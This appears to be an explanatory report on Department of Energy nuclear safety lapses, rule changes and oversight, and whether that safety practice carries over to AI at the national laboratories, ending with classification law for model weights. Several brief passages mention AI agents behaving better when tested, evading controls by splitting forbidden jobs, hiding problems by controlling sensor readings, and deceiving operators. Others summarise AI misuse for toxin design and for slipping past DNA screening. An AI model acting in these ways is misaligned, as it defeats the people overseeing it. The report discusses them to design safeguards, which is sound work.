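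An underground air monitor detected the release late on 14 February and switched the ventilation to filters, but a little contamination leaked past them. About 20 workers received small doses of radiation. A monitoring centre at New Mexico State University then found traces of the contamination on an air filter outside the site. Department investigators eventually matched the damage to the Los Alamos drum and its contents. The repository did not accept waste again until 2017.

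The break-in at Y-12 was a security failure. Y-12 is a plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences at night and reached the main storage building, where they painted slogans and splashed blood on the wall. Some cameras had been broken for months, and guards had grown used to false alarms from wildlife. One guard heard the intruders hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance.

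A guard eventually drove up and found them waiting. The Department's inspector general then discovered that federal managers had known about the backlog of repairs. The managers had instructions to judge the contractors by results and leave the methods to them. The contractors had been earning good ratings, so this oversight had made a badly defended site look secure.

### Can good organisations prevent such accidents?

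In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a dangerous system will sometimes have a serious accident, however good its staff are, if it is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each step quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Extra safeguards may even make things worse by adding complexity.

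A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which seemed to do better than Perrow's theory predicted. Leaders put safety first, several people checked the same thing, and junior staff could act without waiting for permission. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Crews also trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. This account became known as high-reliability theory, and the Department's stop-work authority and feedback step draw on similar ideas.

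The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records about American nuclear weapons. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it sounded the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

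Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better, and he added a political element. Organisations have several goals besides safety, and the people in them protect their careers. They may hide errors, blame the lowest-ranking person involved or present a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. Overlapping checks also fail together when everyone assumes somebody else has done the checking.

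The Department's record supports Sagan's political argument more than Perrow's technical one. The incidents with the rods and the cat litter resulted from failures to take basic precautions. Plutonium work is also not very tightly coupled, since Los Alamos could stop most of it for years. The broken cameras at Y-12, the retaliation that staff described at Sandia and the second fire at Rocky Flats all involved people who knew about a problem, or should have known, and did not act on it. The drum comes closest to the kind of accident Perrow described, because neither the salts nor the litter was especially dangerous on its own.

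Supporters of high-reliability theory could reply that a supervisor did notice the rods and that the filters caught most of the release. Both theories can explain a near miss, one as a success for the safeguards and the other as luck, so these cases cannot settle the dispute. A fairer test would compare accident rates for similar amounts of hazardous work, but secrecy and inconsistent reporting make that difficult. The laboratories also have less chance to learn from routine practice than the Berkeley group's examples, such as carrier crews, who land aircraft every day and learn from each landing. A weapons laboratory does many unusual jobs and rarely has to use its most serious safeguards.

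### Rewriting the rules

In 2025 the Department began overhauling its safety orders for a programme to build at least three experimental commercial reactors by 4 July 2026. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the Department had shared the new orders with the reactor companies but not with the public. The Department published them in February. By NPR's count, they were about 750 pages shorter than the old versions, a cut of roughly two-thirds.

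The most important deletion was the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle, which requires operators to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. Critics argue that it has no clear stopping point and that operators spend a lot of money avoiding doses too small to have a proven effect. Defenders answer that nobody has shown small doses to be harmless.

The Department told FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, that the orders removed redundant paperwork and "do not loosen environmental, safety, or security regulations". That is a fair defence of some of the cuts, since important requirements can be hard to find in long rules, but it does not fit the removal of ALARA, which was a separate duty on top of the legal limit. Lyman (2026) objects in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*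 that the new standards are too vague to enforce and leave much of the judgement to the companies.

These orders cover the new reactors, but the Department is also revising the rules for its weapons sites. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) puts the number of orders under review at roughly 80. In March the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed several changes that had already happened or stalled:

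- In December 2024, before the current administration took office, the Department removed requirements for safety software from its quality assurance order.
- Work on a new order about the safety basis "slowed to a halt" during 2025.
- In December 2025 NNSA cancelled the directives behind its headquarters reviews of nuclear safety, which had taken place every two years for nearly two decades.
- In January 2026 the Secretary approved a revision of the regulation that protects workers from radiation.

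NNSA wants to make weapons faster. Its administrator, Williams (2026), told Congress that the agency would now see itself as a producer that delivers "at speed", and not only as a scientific steward of old weapons. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse the agency of cutting corners on safety to make more warhead cores. Los Alamos is one of the two sites meant to make them. Faster work under revised rules is not necessarily more dangerous, but it requires good inspection while staff adjust to the changes, and inspection has weakened.

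The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It fell to two in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Thomas Summers left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027. The Board loses the power to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings after a year without a quorum, a limit it passed in January 2026. GAO notes that it can then offer only non-binding advice. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) criticized the White House in November for still not having nominated enough members.

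Department officials told GAO that the vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the Board. Those dealings got much worse in 2026. In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the Department had explicitly refused eight requests for access in six months, and called the Board's difficulties the most significant in its history. NNSA had shut the Board's staff out of a regular telephone call about safety and stopped sending them some reports. NNSA's reasons included that the material was for internal use or concerned decisions it had not yet made. But the law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work.

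NNSA had approved permanent exemptions from the Part 830 safety basis requirements for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. There may be good technical reasons for the exemptions, but NNSA refused to show the Board the expert reviews behind them. The Board also had to abandon a review of Pantex's electrical testers, which must not send stray current into a weapon. The Department missed an April deadline to respond to the Sandia investigation.

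Federal supervision had already decreased temporarily when funding lapsed at the start of fiscal year 2026. According to an April letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), NNSA sent most of its federal staff home while contractors continued nuclear operations. The Board continued its own oversight during the lapse.

The public can also see less. *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) reported in July that the Board had stopped posting many of its routine reports on the sites, at least temporarily. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that in late November the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site where the laboratories conduct underground plutonium experiments.

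## Whether nuclear safety practice carries over to AI

Even an uneven safety tradition might make the laboratories more careful with AI than companies that have never handled plutonium. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The laboratories analyse hazards before they start work.
2. The people who train and run their AI models share that habit.
3. The same kind of analysis works on the hazards of AI.
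4. The habit survives pressure to deliver quickly.

The laboratories can credibly claim to analyse hazards first, since the Department's rules require it for all dangerous work. Technicians at Los Alamos still broke a plutonium limit when they lined up rods of the metal for a photograph, but the supervisor could see at once that something was wrong because someone had already worked out how much plutonium was too much.

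A better objection is that analysts overlook things. The Los Alamos safety analysis left out the possibility of a truck going over a cliff, although the road and the cliff were both familiar. Analysts would probably miss more in a field as new as AI.

### Safety rules at a computing centre

A supercomputer building is an industrial site with high-voltage equipment, heavy machinery and large volumes of cooling water. The Department's ordinary safety rules cover all of these, and its nuclear rules mostly do not apply.

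| Rule | Does it apply to a computing centre? | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Worker safety and health (Part 851 of the Department's regulations) | Yes | Electric shock, fire, falls, chemicals |
| Integrated Safety Management | Yes, for hazardous jobs | Planning of work such as replacing a power unit |
| Cybersecurity order | Yes | Theft, tampering and unauthorised access |
| Radiation protection (Part 835) | Only where work exposes people to radiation | Radiation doses |
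| Safety basis (Part 830) | No, only to nuclear facilities above a certain hazard level | Releases of radioactive material |
| Limits to prevent chain reactions | No, only where there is enough plutonium or uranium | Accidental chain reactions |

None of these rules deals with what a model might do after it is trained. An electrician who replaces a power unit on Aurora needs a plan for isolating the current. A researcher who starts a training run on the same machine needs computing time and must follow security and data rules, but does not need an analysis of the finished model's abilities. It is also unclear whether a worker's right to stop a dangerous job would protect an engineer who stopped a training run because the model might later help someone make a weapon.

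The nuclear rules that came closest to covering AI applied to software that controls or analyses a nuclear facility. The Department removed those requirements from its quality assurance order in December 2024.

Nuclear work and AI development also involve different people. The Argonne staff who trained AuroraGPT are computer scientists, and their job doesn't require experience with plutonium. Laboratory safety habits matter even less when a company trains the model, as Arcee AI is due to do for Genesis-Science-1, and as OpenAI and Anthropic do for the models most laboratory staff use.

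The best reply is that computer scientists at the weapons laboratories have a careful tradition of their own. Since nuclear testing ended, they have had to show how far to trust their simulations. They check the results against experiments. They also estimate a warhead's margin, which is how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and the uncertainty in that margin. If the uncertainty is 5 units, a margin of 20 is comfortable, but a margin of 6 would be a warning.

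This tradition should carry over to AI more easily than glovebox rules, because checking a model's predictions against experiments is similar work. But it is meant to catch wrong answers, so it would not flag a model that gave a correct recipe for a nerve agent.

### The rules for AI

The main federal policy on agencies' own use of AI is the White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects in writing. If a company keeps the model's code and weights secret, the agency can test the model by sending it questions and studying the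 answers. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system.

Much of the laboratories' work falls outside the memo. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, or AI that scientists use to do research, unless the research is meant to develop an AI application for an agency. An agent that runs chemistry experiments is therefore exempt if the aim is to learn chemistry, but not if the aim is to develop the agent for the Department. The memo's legal definition of an agency also excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, which include 16 of the 17 laboratories. However, the memo does cover AI that others develop or use "on behalf of" an agency. This may still include a laboratory's work for the Department, though the text does not make that clear.

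The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy approved on 29 December, closes part of this gap. It repeats the exemption for research but names the Genesis Mission as an example of work that is not exempt. The Department's Chief AI Officer must approve every high-impact use before it starts, including new uses of approved tools. Staff remain responsible for checking what a model produces.

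For contractors, however, the policy refers to existing rules, including the budget office's directives. It may be unclear to a contractor's employee working on Genesis which requirements apply. The Department of Energy has filed a copy of the policy under a name that begins with "archive", so the department may since have replaced or withdrawn it.

The budget office's memo lets a pilot of limited size and length skip the minimum requirements if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, though staff should still apply them where feasible. The Department's policy also bars pilots from involving sensitive data or critical operations. A nine-month Genesis project at a laboratory could plausibly qualify.

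The Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must review each waiver every year and publish a summary. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 agencies' compliance plans in 2025 and found no confirmation in them that any waiver had been granted.

### Who accepts the risk

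The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) explains how officials should identify high-impact uses of AI. The people in charge of each use fill in a checklist written by a working group. The Department's information office also asks for the checklist when it reviews AI purchases. A governance board, chaired by the Deputy Secretary, settles policy disputes and must meet at least once a year. All its members are federal employees. Laboratory staff, who know far more about the models, can give advice but cannot take part in decisions.

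Self-reporting is also normal in nuclear work, but a contractor that wants to run a plutonium building has to send its safety analysis to federal staff, who can refuse approval. For AI, both the budget office and the Department want officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and the Department's stated reason is to deploy AI more quickly. The budget office encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the result the AI is meant to achieve. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board because it distrusted combining responsibility for results with authority to accept risks in weapons production. The memo does require an independent review before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use, which helps if the responsible official has reported the use as high-impact.

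Some of the Department's AI guidance is not binding. Its risk management playbook, published in 2022, lists AI risks and ways to prevent them. A 2024 guide to generative AI recommends keeping a person involved throughout a system's life. The compliance plan has the more ambitious goal of encouraging industry bodies to develop "Nuclear Quality standards for AI". Nuclear quality standards require a company to record where a part came from, who inspected it and how the company corrected any defects. AI developers could keep similar records of training data, model versions and test results. These records would help investigators after an accident, but developers could not use them to predict how a model would behave in a new situation.

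### What the auditors found

Auditors have mostly looked at whether the Department has the basic means to govern AI. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (December 2024) examined AI in intelligence work. The Department had met one of the two legal requirements for which it was mainly responsible. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) listed nine recommendations on cybersecurity and information technology that the Department had not fully carried out, including one to develop a strategy for managing cyber risk.

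A year after the intelligence audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) still called for a comprehensive framework for governing AI. The Department issued its generative AI policy 12 days later. The inspector general also described problems that a new policy cannot easily fix: some contractors still judged their cybersecurity against outdated requirements, some sites took direction from their local federal office but not from the Department's central information office, and some site officials resisted central demands as "unfunded mandates".

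The accounting firm KPMG found similar problems in an audit for the DOE Office of Inspector General. The full report is not public, but the Office's summary, *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), describes outdated contract terms, an incomplete inventory of computer systems and a risk monitoring programme that the Department had not fully implemented. The Department accepted all 11 recommendations.

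These findings matter for AI because the Department cannot assess a system it does not know it has, and the number of systems is growing quickly across the government. GAO (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 selected agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. The findings are still a fairly weak guide to how carefully the laboratories handle models, since a well-run AI team can work inside a badly organised department.

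### Testing models and studying their flaws

The Genesis Mission's models team has promised the most relevant technical work. The US Department of Energy wants it to build open tests of each model's "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety". A robust model gives much the same answer after a trivial change to the question, and one that generalises works on data unlike its training data. Robustness, generalizability and scientific validity all concern whether a model gets the right answer. Only the safety tests would assess what harm it could do, and the team's April 2026 fact sheet contains no results, pass mark or consequence for a model that fails. The team is also building the mission's agents, so it will test its own products unless the Department brings in someone else.

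The laboratories have researchers who could help. Oak Ridge opened a Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers might exploit AI. Its scientists have also won time on the Department's largest computers for research that AIwire described in May 2025 as work on trustworthy AI for science and engineering.

At Livermore, Bhavya Kailkhura helped write *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), which tested the effects of shrinking language models to make them cheaper to run. Storing the weights with moderately lower precision did little harm to the models' fairness, privacy and resistance to misuse. Removing half the weights did much more damage, even when the model still performed well on ordinary tests. A laboratory that compresses a large open-weight model to run on its own machines may therefore need to test the compressed copy separately for safety.

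Researchers at Los Alamos have worked on a different weakness, in which an attacker can change an image so slightly that people do not notice but a model misclassifies it. Their method, called LoRID, adds random noise to the image and then uses another model to remove the noise, which tends to erase the attacker's changes as well.

In early 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at several laboratories spent a day trying commercial models on their own research problems. Such events can reveal scientific mistakes that a company's staff would miss, but they mainly measure usefulness. This work and the nuclear classifier that NNSA developed with Anthropic show expertise in security, reliability and dangerous knowledge. The laboratories have published less on models that deceive their operators or act against instructions, both of which the failed FASST bill listed as risks.

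### Known physics and learned behaviour

Reactor engineers can predict many accidents because they know the equations for heat, pressure and neutrons. They can calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops, and estimate how often the pump and its backup will fail together. Warhead designers can make similar calculations for the switches that block stray electricity. Both groups check their calculations with experiments and use the physics to extend the results to conditions they have not tested.

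Nobody has comparable equations for a large language model, and engineers do not assign functions to its individual weights. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal processes, but not well enough to derive what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. They have to test it, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Unlike pumps, some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it.

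Supporters of the nuclear approach can point out that it already accounts for human behavior, which equations cannot predict. Analysts estimate how often an operator will misread a gauge or skip a step, then design the plant so that one mistake does not cause a disaster. They could treat an AI model as another unreliable operator.

This is a good reply, but the figures for human error come from decades of people doing similar tasks. A developer may replace a model after a few months, which leaves little time to collect comparable data. A second operator also has a good chance of catching the first one's error because people make different mistakes, while two copies of a model are likely to miss the same errors.

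Suppose an agent issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 sessions, and a second model that checks its commands misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 sessions. But if half the agent's dangerous commands come from a blind spot that the checker shares completely, one gets through about every 2,000 sessions, which is fifty times as often. A different developer's model might make a better checker, though models trained on much the same internet text may still share some blind spots.

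The most promising way to apply nuclear methods to AI is to design safeguards that do not depend on the model behaving well. Nuclear analysts often begin by calculating what an accident would do if no controls worked. They could likewise assume that an AI agent will issue the worst command available, and make sure that the equipment cannot carry it out. This works better when the agent can cause harm only through equipment that the laboratory controls.

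### A safety basis for a robot chemist

Automated research is a good test of whether nuclear safety practice carries over to AI because it combines AI with familiar physical hazards. Berkeley Lab's A-Lab, for example, has used robots to mix and heat powders since 2023, with software choosing many of the recipes. Executive Order 14363 directed the Secretary of Energy to review the standards such facilities need, but did not set any.

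In a hypothetical room of 100 cubic metres, a language-model agent plans chemical reactions and sends commands to pumps, heaters and a robotic arm. The law does not require a nuclear safety basis for this room, although worker safety rules require a written plan for handling the chemicals. If a laboratory used the nuclear format anyway, a one-page version might look like this.

| Line | Entry | Can staff fill it in? |
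|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent plans and runs reactions with listed chemicals. It cannot order supplies or reach the internet. | Yes |
| Inventory | At most 1.5 litres of acetone in the room, and a maximum amount of every other chemical | Yes |
| Fire | A complete spill stays well below the concentration that can burn, once it mixes with the air. Ventilation removes pockets of vapour. | Yes |
| Runaway reaction | Vessels hold 50 millilitres and sit behind a shield. A separate thermostat cuts the heat at 120°C. | Yes for known reactions, partly for new ones |
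| Toxic products | Everything harmful that the agent could make from the inventory | No, only the known compounds |
| Dangerous commands | How often the agent will issue one | Only an upper limit, for sessions like those in testing |
| Evasion | How likely the agent is to get round a control, for instance by splitting a forbidden job into permitted steps | No |
| Information | The agent may not give users instructions for making listed poisons. | The rule, but not how often it will fail |
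| Changes | A new model, further training or a new chemical requires a fresh review. | Yes, but nobody knows which changes to a model are harmless |
| Stop rule | Stop if vapour reaches 10% of the concentration that can burn, a vessel passes 120°C, the agent requests a forbidden action twice in a day, or anyone presses the button. | Yes |

The fire safety limit does not depend on how the agent behaves. Acetone vapour can burn when it makes up about 2.5% of the air. A common safety limit is a quarter of that, 0.625%, which in this room is 625 litres of vapour. About 1.9 litres of liquid acetone would produce that much, so a limit of 1.5 litres leaves a margin. Even if the agent poured all of it onto the floor, the average concentration would stay below 0.625%. Acetone vapour is heavier than air and can collect near the floor, so the room also needs ventilation.

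The stop system should turn off the heaters and the pumps that add chemicals, but keep the cooling and ventilation running. Some reactions heat up dangerously if the cooling stops, just as a nuclear reactor needs cooling after it shuts down. The stop system has to read its own sensors directly, because an agent that controls the readings could hide a problem, deliberately or by mistake. Someone outside the project should approve the restart.

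Staff can use simulated sessions to estimate how often the agent will issue a dangerous command. If it completes 3,000 sessions without issuing one, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 sessions. At 20 sessions a day, that would still allow up to about seven dangerous commands a year, and the estimate holds only if the real sessions resemble the simulated ones. The physical limits therefore have to work every time the agent makes a mistake.

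The toxic products line is the hardest. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model that normally steered drug design away from toxic molecules and changed it to steer toward them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their target for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX and many compounds that do not appear on any control list. The researchers made none of them, and many would probably be impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. Still, a laboratory that checks the agent's plans against a list of known poisons will miss a new one, and the gas sensors may not detect it either.

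A laboratory could reduce the risk by stocking fewer chemicals, allowing only reactions that chemists already understand, and having a person approve every new product. Each restriction would also make the agent less useful, since the Genesis Mission is meant to discover new compounds quickly. Plutonium handlers must also balance safety against output, but they usually know what they are making.

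### Biology and information that spreads

Equipment limits help much less when the dangerous product is information. A protein design, a set of instructions or a file of weights can leave the building without setting off a sensor, and nobody can reliably get it back.

*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, discusses this problem in biology. Its concern is dual-use research, which could help people cure diseases or cause them. AI and automated experiments could make it easier to alter a dangerous virus or bacterium. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Genesis order came out while the government was still revising its main rules on such research.

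President Trump had ordered those revisions in May 2025. The White House science office was supposed to do three things:

- revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA
- replace the withdrawn 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens
- plan how to track and limit risky research that the government does not fund

By December 2025, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture had banned funding for gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, but several of the other updates were unfinished. Sokhansanj and Arnold want the government to finish them and clarify how they apply to research with AI, and they see the Genesis Mission as a good occasion to do so.

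AI also makes the screening harder. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The software's suppliers improved it, but it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Argonne's MProt-DPO is also a protein design model, though a laboratory can control who uses it and for what.

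Government models become difficult to control once outsiders combine them with their own experiments. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that federal rules can clearly govern research the government pays for, but may not reach a private scientist who uses a federal model and then does the biology elsewhere. The Department can vet people who log in to its Platform but not everyone who downloads an open-weight model, so it would have to test for dangerous biological abilities before release. The five gates for Genesis-Science-1 include no such test.

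### Working to a deadline

When a safety question comes up late, AI developers can pause a training run within minutes and resume from a saved copy of the weights. By contrast, stopping work in the Los Alamos plutonium building delayed some of it for more than three years. Managers should therefore find a pause in AI work much easier to accept, at least until the laboratory releases the weights.

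But the Department is asking for speed in both its AI programme and its safety rules. Applicants to supply the first data for Genesis-Science-1 had two weeks to pass all five gates and deliver the data. In the same month, August 2026, the Department announced the results of Project Velocity, its review of operating rules. The Department revised 46 directives and cancelled four, according to a letter from Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in November.

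The Department of Energy argues that it was acting on more than thirty years of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others, who had found its rules needlessly complicated. The argument has some merit, since the packers at Los Alamos used the wrong cat litter despite having a long rulebook.

Kaptur and Murray fear that the changes weaken safety protections and end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. They asked which risk analyses the Department had carried out before making the changes, and whether the contractors had drafted any of the new wording. They are members of the opposition party requesting an investigation, so their letter does not establish that safety has become worse. Standardised reporting is one of the nuclear practices most worth copying for AI. If each laboratory recorded its agents' mistakes in its own way, or not at all, other laboratories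 could repeat them.

The Department also has fewer people to check the work. It lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, over a fifth, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The inspector general does not say how many of them supervised safety. Contractors employ most laboratory staff, so the people doing the experiments may be as careful as before. But a contractor under pressure to deliver is more likely to skip safety steps if the federal office overseeing it is short of staff, and few of the remaining supervisors are likely to have experience evaluating AI agents.

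## How classification changes who can check a model

Few federal supervisors have the skills to evaluate an AI agent, and even fewer people are allowed to examine one that works on nuclear weapons, because classification rules limit who can see the model, its training data and its mistakes. Congress and successive presidents wrote those rules with documents and blueprints in mind, and how they apply to model weights is often unclear.

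### Two kinds of secret

The United States has two main systems of classification. The Atomic Energy Act establishes Restricted Data, which covers all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium and enriched uranium, or using those materials to generate energy. An executive order establishes national security information, which covers everything else the government classifies, including information about spy satellites and diplomatic cables.

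| | Restricted Data | National security information |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| How information becomes secret | From the moment it exists, if it fits the definition | An authorised official decides |
| How long it stays secret | Until the Department declassifies it | Usually until a set date, often within 25 years |
| Information from private citizens | Covered, if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy decides so in writing | Not covered unless the government owns or controls it |

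The rules for Restricted Data are a little looser than its common label, "born secret", implies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), staff must treat new information that fits the definition as secret until the Department's classification director decides. The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, the director must not do so. Most basic science and civilian reactor technology is presumed open, while detailed weapon designs and the behaviour of materials inside a nuclear explosion are presumed secret.

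To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know," meaning that their job requires that particular information. Even a plutonium chemist with the highest clearance may not read about a warhead's electronics unless the job requires it.

Facts that are harmless separately can also be classified when combined. One public table might list the shipments that leave a plant, and another might list what each type of shipment contains. Anyone with both could work out how many warheads the plant makes. The regulations' term for this is classification by association. Classification by compilation applies to a large number of similar facts when their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify secrecy. A language model's training data is a very large compilation, and the model can make associations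 that nobody requested.

### Are the weights secret?

The regulations define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. They do not mention weights, so the status of a weights file depends on whether someone could extract classified information from it. Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it when a user asks in the right way. If a tester extracts a warhead dimension from a model, the model's weights clearly meet the definition.

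A model may still contain Restricted Data even if testers fail to extract any. Staff must protect anything that might contain Restricted Data at the highest level it could require until a qualified person has reviewed it. The Department reviews documents for release line by line, but it can't review a model's billions of weights that way. Restricted Data also never expires automatically, so a model trained on it will probably stay secret indefinitely, whether or not anyone finds a secret in it.

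The generative AI policy that the Department of Energy approved in December 2025 does not address whether a model's weights inherit the classification of their training data, and it does not cover national security systems. It requires staff to respect the markings on any data they use for training, and to control who may train or fine-tune a model according to how sensitive the data is. If a model's output contains controlled data, staff must follow the usual procedures for a leak.

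The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) bars agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet or any other environment not approved for such information. It does not settle the classification status of model weights. The office oversees national security information, so a ruling on Restricted Data would have to come from the Department of Energy.

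Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes Chandler, a language model that the weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained together on data they cannot easily share. Each laboratory kept its data in place and trained a copy of the model on its own computers. At the end of each training phase, software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for the next phase.

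The laboratories signed a memorandum on how to transfer the weights, and they are still working to ensure that the model does not memorise or reproduce the data. Both precautions make sense only if weights can contain secret information. NNSA wants to go further and repeatedly train models on its classified datasets, because commercial models often answer its specialist questions poorly.

Need-to-know restrictions are harder to preserve than secrecy from outsiders. A document system can show a plutonium chemist one file and hide another. A model trained on both files mixes their contents in the same weights, and nobody can reliably block a particular user from part of it. A laboratory could train a separate model for each group, but this would cost more. It could also keep the secrets out of the training data, store them in a database, and let the model retrieve only the documents the user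 may read. This method is easier to check because the database keeps ordinary access rules.

A classified model's output needs review too. Staff can treat an answer as a working paper for up to 180 days, but a trained reviewer must check it before it leaves the group that produced it. If no existing guidance covers a new result, staff must protect it as Secret while the classification director decides, which can take 90 days. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the laboratories' simulations can generate entirely new training data. An agent that runs thousands of simulations could produce far more than human reviewers can read. Sandia is developing an AI tool that flags sensitive details in design files before they go to the classification office, but the normal review will continue, according to Sandia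 Lab News (2026).

### The hydrogen bomb article

A company might train a model only on public text and still find that it can explain something secret. The closest legal precedent is a 1979 case about a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from public sources and interviews. That February, the magazine *The Progressive* sent his draft to the Department and asked it to check its technical accuracy. The Department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

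Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979) accepts that some of the material was already public. But he found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not, and that it described the weapon more completely and accurately than anything in print. Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts and guess correctly. Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He also thought that wrongly silencing a magazine would be serious, but that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war.

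The magazine asked Warren to reconsider after its side discovered that two secret reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. One contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. In June, Warren's court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, kept the injunction in place. He ruled that the Department's mistake in declassifying the reports had not put them in the public domain, and he dismissed newspaper accounts of the concepts as too vague and speculative to count.

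The government dropped the case that autumn after other newspapers published the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. No appeals court ever ruled on it, so it is a weak precedent, and the argument about assembling public facts remains untested.

### Can a public model produce a secret?

Language models select and combine scattered facts, which is what worried Warren about Morland. The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had learned only from public text. They suggest that only the answers might be secret if a company keeps the model's weights and can filter what it tells users. If anyone can download the weights and retrieve the information, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment the model learned that information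 in training.

A company's model is unlikely to become secret without anyone noticing, although the Department could act quickly if it wanted to. The regulations require the Secretary or the deputy to decide in writing before private information counts as Restricted Data, and the Department must publish a notice of the decision. This has happened very rarely. The Federation of American Scientists knew of it happening to SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, and to at least one similar technology.

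The law also punishes only people who intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe that the information will be used to harm it or help a foreign country. Zhang and Henderson think that Warren set a low bar, because he inferred *The Progressive*'s "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the article. They add that AI companies regularly warn about nuclear risks from their own models, which a prosecutor could use against them. But a general statement that future models may be dangerous is much weaker evidence than the warning the Department gave the magazine about a specific text.

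Accuracy also matters. A model may produce ten incompatible bomb designs, and a user without secret knowledge cannot tell whether any of them would work. Such output looks more like the speculation Warren dismissed than like Morland's article. This changes if the model reliably gives the right answer or someone with a clearance confirms it.

The free speech question is also unclear. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study that looks for ways to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still think a government ban on releasing an open model would count as a prior restraint, the advance censorship that American courts are most reluctant to allow.

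Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for asking about a model, since small developers lack large companies' contacts. They also wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach if an ordinary person's AI can reconstruct it. Controlling plutonium and enriched uranium may work better, because a correct weapon design is useless without them.

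### Testing a model against secret knowledge

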